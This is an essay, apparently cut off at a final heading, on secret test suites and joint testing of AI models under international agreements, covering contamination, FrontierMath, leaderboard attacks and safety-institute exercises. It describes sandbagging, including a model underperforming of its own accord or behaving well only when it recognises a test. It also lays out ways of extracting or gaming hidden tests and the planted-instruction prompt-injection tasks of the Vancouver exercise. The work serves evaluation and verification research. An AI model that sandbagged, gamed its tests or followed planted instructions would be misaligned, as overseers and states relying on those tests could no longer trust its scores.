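# Secret test suites and joint testing of AI models under international agreements

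## Why an AI agreement might need secret tests

A secret test suite, or held-out test suite, is a set of test questions that an evaluator keeps from the developers of the AI models being tested and out of those models' training data. Companies and government agencies already use such suites to compare commercial models. An international agreement on AI could use them too. States might agree that a model must pass certain tests before its developer trains it further or releases it, and each state would then want evidence that the others' models had really passed. No agreement of this kind exists. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but that is a much smaller step than examining each other's models.

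### How a test works, and how publishing it spoils it

A test consists of items, each a single question or task. On a multiple-choice item, the model picks one of several listed answers. On an open-ended item, it writes its own answer, and a person or a second model marks it against a rubric, a description of what an answer must contain to earn each score. The evaluator also decides how to word the prompts, how many attempts the model gets and how to combine the marks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, uses "protocol" to mean all of these choices together. An agreement would add a threshold, the score that separates a pass from a fail.

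Suppose two states agree that nobody may release a model that is good at finding security flaws in power station software. Their experts write 100 small programs with one flaw in each, and decide that a model that finds more than 20 of the flaws may not be released. They publish the programs so that developers can check their own models. One developer has a model that finds 70. The developer could weaken the model's general coding skill, but customers pay for that skill, so it trains the model to answer "no flaw" on these 100 programs, which is much cheaper. The model now passes the test because it finds only 3 of the published flaws, but it is as dangerous as before because it still finds about 70 in any 100 similar unpublished programs.

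If the experts had kept the programs secret, the developer would not have known which ones the model should fail. But a secret suite has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose a model can find 20% of flaws of this kind. On 100 programs drawn at random, its expected score is 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so in about 95 draws out of 100 it would find between 12 and 28. With 400 programs, the range narrows to roughly 16–24% of the programs. The evaluator also needs items for working out how to prompt the model, which is called elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can hide an ability. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES advises using 70–80% of a suite to tune the prompts and settings and only the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

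### Scoring low and scoring high

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. It gives two examples of why countries might want to evaluate each other's models: to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly, or to back up a claim about some quality of a model. The power-station test serves the first purpose. It sets a limit on a dangerous capability, so a model passes by scoring low. A safety certificate serves the second, and a model passes by scoring high. For example, evaluators might send the model 100 requests for help with an attack on a power station and require it to refuse at least 95. There is less official guidance on tests of behaviour. The NAAIMES document deals mostly with capability tests and leaves "propensity"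 tests, which measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way, to possible later publications.

A state whose models face both tests wants a low score on flaw-finding and a high score on refusals, and it may want those scores whether or not they are accurate.

Secrecy protects the refusal test better than the flaw-finding test. A developer that wants to inflate its refusal score needs the actual requests or good guesses at them. Without those, it has to train the model to refuse across the whole range of likely attacks, which is roughly what the agreement was meant to achieve (unless the model can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test). Lowering the flaw-finding score requires only the topic, which the developer would know from the agreement itself. It can train the model to do badly on anything that resembles a search for security flaws, while keeping some way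 to switch the skill back on. This is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, and Scher and Thiergart point out that a model might also do it of its own accord. A secret suite is therefore a weaker safeguard when the agreement limits what a model is capable of.

### Contamination, leakage and teaching to the test

Test questions can get into a model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. Developers collect training text from the web, where people sometimes post tests with their answers. This is called contamination, and it means the model's score partly reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that solved one problem from a public coding test and then wrote out the next four word for word, including a typo in the original. When the researchers counted as wrong every item that showed this kind of memorization,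 the model's average over 20 tests fell by 16.6 points. Such output is good evidence that the test was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the test got there.

Leakage is a broader term that includes contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) follows earlier work in using it for any feature of a test that lets a model use information it should not have. With a secret test under an agreement, leakage means any route by which information about the test reaches the tested side, such as an indiscreet employee, a stolen laptop, or a server that records the questions. It can do damage even if no test items enter the developer's training data. For example, it is useful for a developer to learn just that all the test programs are short and written in C.

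Teaching to the test is deliberate, and a developer can do it without having seen any real test items. The developer writes practice problems in the style of the test, or tunes the model to the expected answer format, and the score rises faster than the model's wider ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and describes how its traces differ from those of contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce test items that appear nowhere in its prompt, while a model that has only been taught to the test does well on the familiar version and scores lower when an evaluator slightly rewrites the tasks. A held-out suite prevents contamination while it stays secret, but it can only hinder teaching to the test, because the subject and rough format of an official test are likely to become known.

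### Open-weight and closed models

How long a suite can stay secret depends largely on how the evaluator accesses the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces. An evaluator can copy them to its own machines, disconnect those machines from the internet and run the whole test there without the developer learning anything about it.

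A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send each question over a network. The server must read a question to answer it, which lets the developer keep a copy. A contract may forbid the developer to look at the questions or train on them. That may be enough between companies under one legal system, but a rival state could not easily check that the developer had complied. A cautious evaluator would therefore have to use each question in only one test. The preparatory questions add to the problem because they pass through the same servers beforehand and show the developer what sort of test is coming.

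### Who could hold the questions

Governments now do much of their testing of advanced models through AI safety institutes, public bodies set up for this purpose. Two of the best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Since November 2024 they have worked together in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026), but not China.

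The custodian of a secret test suite is the institute that holds it and decides who may see or run it. Whether a foreign government such as China's would accept an institute in that role depends partly on how independent it is of its own government, and the American institute has been unsettled. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

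In July 2026 NIST launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which shows what a custodian does when the parties trust it. NIST (2026) describes the agency as a neutral third party. Owners of unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in an isolated environment and publishes the scores. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. Participation is voluntary, and NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory giving NIST an unreleased model on those terms, or an American laboratory giving one to a Chinese ministry.

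Rival states could fill the custodian's role in three broad ways. The simplest is for each state to test the other's models with its own suite. The tester has a strong reason to test thoroughly and need not trust anyone else's questions. But it also has a reason to find fault, and the tested state cannot easily dispute a fail on questions it has never seen. The tester also risks helping its rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a test of a model's skill at cyberattack, for example, may contain sensitive knowledge, and that a numerical measure of a dangerous capability could guide a rival trying to build it. Elicitation methods can help a rival too. Evaluators found that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later wrote that instruction into their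 products.

An international body could instead hold one suite and test everyone's models. A pass would then mean the same thing in each country, and neither rival would have to show its questions to the other. Both would have to trust the body, though its staff might be loyal to their own countries. The body would also need people who can write good questions about cyberweapons or pathogens, and many of them work for the governments it is supposed to be independent of.

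The remaining option is for experts from both states to write, run and score the test together. Each side can watch the other, so neither has to take the result on trust. But half of the team works for the state under test. The suite is therefore not secret from that state unless its experts are cut off from home until the test is over, or the team draws the items at the last moment from a pool too large to pass on. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the models and the testing equipment, and Bucknall and colleagues note that either side could use this access to compromise them. They consider evaluation harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification research or writing common protocols, but they do not advise against trying.

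### What any arrangement has to achieve

Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements for a test, regardless of who runs it: it must be run on the right model, it must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure what it is meant to measure. Outside testing in 2024 was far from meeting these requirements between adversaries. According to Scher and Thiergart, it relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting in bad faith.

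A state could submit a weaker model than the one it actually uses, and MIRI's *Summary* of the study specifically mentions this trick. An evaluator who sees only a closed model's answers cannot tell which model produced them. Differences can also arise innocently, and NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Scher and Thiergart propose computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights and code during the test and comparing it with a hash of the model in training or in use. If the two match, the model is the same. But both sides have to trust the machine that computes the hash.

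A test has to bring two secrets, the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, together on one computer. Whichever side owns that computer might be able to learn the other's secret. Scher and Thiergart consider using data centres that both sides trust, or chips that encrypt what they process so that even the machine's owner can't read it. They doubt that the chips of 2024 would protect the secrets from a determined state.

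They regard both of these as fairly narrow engineering problems, but they think making a test measure the right thing is a long scientific project. According to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. Progress on this problem can also reduce secrecy. An evaluator may need to retrain a model slightly or look at its internal workings to find out what it can really do, and both give the evaluator much closer access to the weights.

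*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. Another country could check the claim that a model refused at least 95 of 100 requests drawn from a secret suite, but not the broader claim that the model is safe. Even so, the test result would not show how the model responds to kinds of requests that nobody thought to include.

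## FrontierMath and public leaderboards: how secret tests leak

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, mostly secret mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test language models. Specialists wrote the problems, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI presented its model o3 the next month with a score of just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. The fact that OpenAI had paid for the test became public the same day.

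### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

Epoch AI set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticised it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only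 Epoch AI would use their work, The Decoder reported.

Epoch AI has described no written agreement that barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that there was a "verbal agreement" not to. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. That may well be true, but no outsider could check it. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set in January, so nobody had independently confirmed o3's 25% score when OpenAI announced it. A company that promises not to train on a test could also still use it in other ways, such as running ten versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one with the best score.

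Besiroglu's reply described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI, but the later clarification said that OpenAI would receive the questions without the answers. Withholding the answers is a real obstacle to cheating, but a company could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems.

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems and decided who else could have them, while Epoch AI held them and ran the tests. The parties to an agreement would probably want one custodian to do all of this. OpenAI could also see most of the problems it would be tested on, while its competitors could see none. Epoch AI describes this kind of ownership as typical of commissioned work, so a state that pays for a secret suite might end up owning it because nobody wrote a different contract. An agreement could let a state pay for questions without letting it read them or decide who else may use them, but those terms would have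 to be written into it.

By 2026 it was clearer which FrontierMath problems and solutions OpenAI had. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 problem statements in the main set, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in a harder set called Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 53 main-set solutions and the other 20 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so it can compare a model's scores on the shared and withheld parts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

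This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, but a small holdout set can reveal only large gaps. With 237 problems in one set and 53 in the other, and scores near 50%, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If a developer gained ten points from leaked solutions, the comparison would probably miss it.

Even the 20 problems that Epoch AI keeps back have left its own machines. Epoch AI has run OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 through both the web app and the API, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Each run sends the questions to OpenAI. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes running such tests on specially protected chips instead.

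OpenAI has since reported, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that a newer model scored 98% on Tier 4. If that figure covers the whole set, leaked solutions can't explain much of it, because the model must have solved nearly all of the problems OpenAI did not have. But once the best model scores 98%, the test is of little further use for telling strong models apart, however well its custodian guarded it.

### How much contamination raises a score

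The effect of contamination in commercial models is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained their own models instead. They took MATH, a public test with 5,000 competition problems, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of it into ordinary web text. They trained a separate model for each number of copies at each of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

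With up to 10 copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, their scores jumped to the maximum. But the models had not learned any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero, the level of models that had never seen the test.

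This check takes an inspector little work, because rewriting old problems is easier than inventing new ones. The study also offers a second check. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which the tester can adjust. Going from no randomness to a normal amount roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because a model reciting a long solution from memory loses its place after one wrong word.

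I would not take the threshold of 100 copies as a safe limit.

Commercial models are thousands of times larger than these, and in the experiment larger models gained more from the same number of copies. After training on a single copy, almost all the models predicted the text of the solutions better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, so a stray copy on the web may do little harm, but a developer that cheats on purpose can repeat the leaked items as often as it likes.

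In an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of test material in 31 models that developers had already released. They compared how well each model continued the original text of two mathematics tests with how well it continued a paraphrase. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the practice questions that come with the tests, which is permissible but makes comparisons unfair if the developer doesn't mention it. Signs that models had seen the actual test questions were rarer. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued 25 items from the MATH test set at every point where the researchers checked. The method can miss leaks, since a model that has seen both the practice and the test questions can look like one that has seen neither.

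SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. For each task, the model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks that it can't see. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, and developers across the industry reported their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to stop as well.

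OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the checks were wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks for OpenAI that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks, for instance, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. The other is contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some original repairs or task descriptions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

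The two faults made each other worse. A model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the function name that the checks require, so it passes where a model that solves the problem independently fails. No leak was needed, because the tasks came from public code that developers use for training anyway. Keeping the list of 500 tasks secret would not have removed that code from the web. A custodian who writes a secret suite by adapting published material has the same problem.

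### How scores alone leak a hidden test

Even if the custodian writes its own questions, shows them to nobody and tells developers only their scores, some information gets out, because each score depends on the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this in *The Ladder*, for machine learning competitions where contestants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose a developer that knows nothing about the subject submits k randomly filled answer sheets to a test with n yes/no questions. The sheets score 50% on average, but with 1,000 questions a sheet typically lands about 1.3 points above or below that. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the developer flips every answer on it, which turns 49% into 51%. Every sheet now scores at least 50%, and the average is 51.3%. For its final submission, the developer answers each question the way most of the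 sheets do.

With 100 sheets, an average of 51.3 are right about any one question, and the standard deviation is 5. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time. In general, when k is much smaller than n, the score rises above one half by about

(1/π) × √(k/n).

For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the gain is 0.318 × 0.316, or 10 points. The developer's score rises from 50% to 60% without the developer learning anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt proved that the gain grows with √(k/n) for a version of the attack that discards sheets scoring below half. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) reverses the answers on those sheets instead, and in his simulation with 1,000 questions the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

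Blum and Hardt also showed that the gain was limited to the answers the leaderboard scored. In their experiment, the contestant submitted 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard scored 4,000. The final submission did far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

In these competitions, contestants can see the questions but not the answers. A developer facing a secret suite would see neither, but the attack doesn't need the questions. The developer can write a program that turns the text of any question into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no, submit 100 such programs as if they were models, and build a final one that takes their vote. An inspector who looked inside the submissions would notice such a crude trick. The attack also works badly on open-ended questions, where a random answer is nearly always wrong.

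Other versions of this would be harder to spot. The refusal test from the previous section has 100 requests for help with an attack. A developer could submit a model that refuses only requests that involve malware. If it scores 40, about 40 of the requests involve malware. A dozen variants like this would give the developer a fair outline of the test, and it could then train the final model to refuse only the kinds of request the test contains.

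It is less clear how often this happens when nobody is trying to cheat. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the website Kaggle and found little sign of inflated scores. The leading entries did slightly better on data the leaderboard had not used. The formula describes a determined attacker, which is probably the right assumption for a rival state but too pessimistic for most companies.

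### Defences and what they cost an inspector

The simplest defence is to score fewer submissions. On 1,000 yes/no questions, a limit of about 25 submissions keeps the gain from the voting attack to 5 points. Adding questions reduces this gain only slowly, and the custodian would need about 100,000 questions to hold 100 submissions to a gain of 1 point. But a strict limit leaves many versions of a model untested. Developers change their models often, sometimes after release, and an honest developer that has failed needs another test to check whether its fix worked.

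A custodian could also report only pass or fail. This helps when the pass mark is far above the score a guesser can reach, because every random sheet then fails and the developer learns nothing. But a pass mark of 50% gives no protection against the voting attack, which uses only whether a sheet scored above or below half. A developer whose score is near the pass mark, wherever it is set, can also change one kind of answer at a time and see whether the result flips. Zheng describes a similar attack on a leaderboard that shows only ranks. The contestant uses two accounts, changes one answer at a time and watches which account is ahead, until every answer is right.

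Pass/fail reporting would also make disputes harder to settle. A state that failed would want to know by how much and on what, and the other states would want to know how far below the limit a passing model was.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, announces a new score only when it is clearly better than the developer's previous best. Suppose the step is 5 points and the best score so far is 70. A submission that scores 72 gets the reply "70" again, and one that scores 76 gets "75", because the method rounds to the nearest step. The developer can see only about 20 new scores between 0 and 100, however many submissions it makes, and never sees the small random differences that the voting attack relies on. In the worst case the error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n rather than the square root of k/n, so a thousand more submissions make little difference. When Blum and Hardt applied a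 version of the Ladder to the Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed.

The guarantee requires many questions. Zheng's rough guide is 1,000 for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point. For real competitions, Blum and Hardt had recommended a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Zheng broke that version, so the custodian should choose the step size itself.

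A more basic problem is that the Ladder was designed for contests, where only a contestant's best result matters. An inspector cares at least as much about a model that has become worse. If a developer's March model refused 96 of 100 attack requests and its June model refuses 60, the Ladder would still show the March score. Under an agreement, the custodian would have to record each version's true score and act on a fail, and use the Ladder only to limit what the developer learns about improvements.

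The most thorough defence is for the custodian to use each question only once, so that a developer that has worked out the answers to the last test gains nothing on the next. But someone has to write the new questions, and the record so far suggests that even experts make many mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems because of errors. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Outsiders can find such errors in a public test, but they may never come to light in a secret test that is used once and then discarded, and a state could fail because of a bad question. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to say whether a model has changed.

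Unsolved mathematics problems partly avoid the risk of leaks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI assembled the set in August 2026. A computer program checks each proof, so there is no answer key to steal and no need to hide the questions. Each model gets one attempt per problem. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI can exclude solved problems when it compares models trained after the solutions appeared. An earlier set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, had a different sponsor, and Epoch AI promised to sell access to its checking programs on equal terms and to give nobody exclusive access.

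Some tests under an agreement might work in a similar way. For example, an inspector can check automatically whether a model has broken into a test system, without knowing in advance how it could be done. Tests of refusals can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge whether a reply would help an attacker. Open problems are also no use where a model is supposed to score low.

### A state with many models to submit

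Even with fresh questions, a developer can raise its score by testing many variants of a model and then publishing the top scorer, a practice Trask and colleagues describe. The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of its models there before a release. No questions leaked, since visitors to the site write their own, but the best of 27 scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

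LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules are the same for everyone, that any company may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more models. This rule may be fair for a commercial leaderboard, but under an international agreement it would favour the state with the most laboratories.

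Submitting more variants of a model raises the chance that one will pass the flaw-finding test from the previous section, which has a limit of 20 flaws in 100 programs. A model that would find 28% of such flaws in the long run is well over the limit, but has a 4.4% chance of passing on one random draw of 100 programs. If the state submits 27 equally capable variants and each gets its own fresh draw, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%, and the state then releases that one with a genuine certificate.

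The custodian could require a second pass on new questions before it issues a certificate. That would reduce the state's chance of getting a certificate from 70% to about 5%, but it would double the number of questions needed for each successful model. It would also fail more honest developers. A model that finds 15% of flaws, well below the limit, would fail about 13% of the time instead of 7%. Alternatively, the custodian could pool the results of all 27 variants, which would clearly show the true rate of 28%. But then a laboratory that had fixed its model would still have the earlier versions' failures counted against it.

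A state can also weaken the Ladder by spreading its submissions over several laboratories. In their simplest version, Blum and Hardt assume that each contestant has one account. Zheng shows that the number of questions needed for a given precision rises in proportion to the number of accounts, so eight laboratories that secretly share their results would require eight times as many questions. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. The obvious remedy is to count all the laboratories in a country as one contestant. Competing companies would object to sharing a limited number of attempts, and their government would have to divide the attempts among them.

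An agreement would also have to define what counts as a new model. A state whose model failed would have a strong incentive to claim that a slightly altered version is a different model and so gets a new set of attempts. The custodian could not easily refute this without examining the weights closely.

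## Joint tests between allied institutes and between competing laboratories

Allied governments have tested AI models together since 2024, and two competing companies tested each other's models in 2025. None of these testers had to worry that a partner would submit 27 variants of a model or pass off an old model as a new one, but they still had trouble getting the same result from the same model. Rival states would face both that difficulty and the risk of cheating.

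### The American and British tests of 2024

In April 2024 the US and UK governments signed a memorandum on AI safety. According to the passage quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), their institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. By December they had tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

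The developers gave both institutes early access to their models. Each institute ran its own tests of what a model could do in biology, cyberattack and software development, and the developer saw the findings before releasing the model. The institutes published the findings a few weeks after the release, in joint reports that listed their scores side by side without combining them.

o1 scored higher than the best comparison model on the American cyber test, which used public challenges, but lower on the British test, which included private ones. The conflicting results did no harm, because the companies had volunteered and neither institute had the power to stop a release. If an agreement had set a pass mark, someone would have had to decide which test counted.

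### The network's exercises in San Francisco and Paris

The international network of institutes ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The exercises were linked to meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The San Francisco exercise was a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, hallucination and multilingual performance. The network learned from its early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

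For Paris, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing collections and translated them into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules (jailbreaking). Singapore then ran all the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model, the judge, graded the answers, and the institutes' staff graded them again in the languages they could read.

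Safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, but the difference stayed within about 10–15%. Jailbreaking prompts got past them most often. Vij and colleagues warn that most languages had few human markers, and that markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see how much the set-up affected the results.

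The United States took no part in the Paris exercise or the next one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) probably overstates the change when it describes this as a withdrawal from joint testing commitments and calls the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. The American institute hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, when the network took its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States was still a member in July 2026. But NIST said in February 2026 that its institute would use the network to advocate for American interests, which is a narrower aim than testing models together.

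### Vancouver: agents that leak data or help with fraud

The Vancouver exercise is the largest the network has run. All nine members other than the United States took part. They tested agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the strand on cybersecurity.

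*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's strand. In some, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a planted instruction that it should ignore, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest are innocent requests that are easy to carry out carelessly, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which contains a password.

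There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran them on two models that the report does not name, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Human markers passed Model A on an average of about 46% of tasks (33–57% depending on the language) and Model B on about 23% (14–35%). The highest of these scores was below the lowest category score in Paris, although the models and tasks were different. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and each model attempted each task only once.

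The pass rates also mix safety with skill. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused the request or if it tried but couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of these tasks. A lack of skill can also make a model look safe. Canadian staff found that Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. They suspected that it was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and they expect such models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Under an agreement, a certificate based on a result like this would need an early expiry date.

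Two judge models marked the same work as the human markers. They disagreed with people on whether a task passed in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges treated this as an innocent request. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people tended to fail it because it had started, but some judges passed it because the task was unfinished. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human markers.

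A judge like this would be of little use for a threshold such as 95 refusals out of 100, because its errors could outnumber the 5 allowed failures several times over. Human marking is better but not perfectly consistent. Markers disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues advise settling such cases before the test starts.

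### Vancouver: cybersecurity and the effect of settings

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two open-weight models, Model E and Model F. They used the 40 tasks of Cybench, a hard public test, and the 79 tasks of Intercode, an easier one. In each task the agent has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text. The United States did not take part, but the testers used a version of Cybench that its institute had written.

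The three institutes first ran the tests with identical settings to check that their systems matched, then varied one setting at a time. In one set of runs, scores differed far more between the two tests than between the two models. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before the testers cut it off, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Changing the instructions had no clear effect either. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, mattered for one model. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by 39% when the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. Seah and colleagues think this was partly because Model F ran with filters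 that removed unlikely words and Model E ran without them. Two testers who agree on a temperature could therefore still get different results if they don't also agree on the filters.

The summary at the end of the same report reverses this finding, saying that Model F was the sensitive one. Nine cooperating institutions missed this small error, and UK AISI repeats it in its own account.

The way testers count repeated attempts can change a score more than any of these settings. Each model tried each Intercode task ten times. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so in 39. If a single success counts as solving a task, Model F gets credit for all 45. If every attempt has to succeed, it gets credit for none, and its score is 57 percentage points lower. An attacker can keep trying, so the right standard is probably to count a single success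 in a test for dangerous capabilities and, equivalently, to fail a model that gives in once in a test of refusals.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. The records showed signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Most of the tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults don't explain all of these failures, but the scores may understate what the models can do.

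### Who wrote the tests and who ran them

Participants in joint tests can have very different roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members mostly translated, marked answers or contributed tasks.

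Kenya is the clearest example. Its institute wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them for the Vancouver exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring system. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. They note that the two countries may have chosen not to, and that the reports may have left out some roles.

This is a sensible way for partners to share the work. A rival state would not accept Kenya's role, because whoever runs the model could change the settings, swap the model or edit the answers before anyone else sees them. The state would want to run the test itself, or at least watch every step.

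### Singapore and South Korea, 2026

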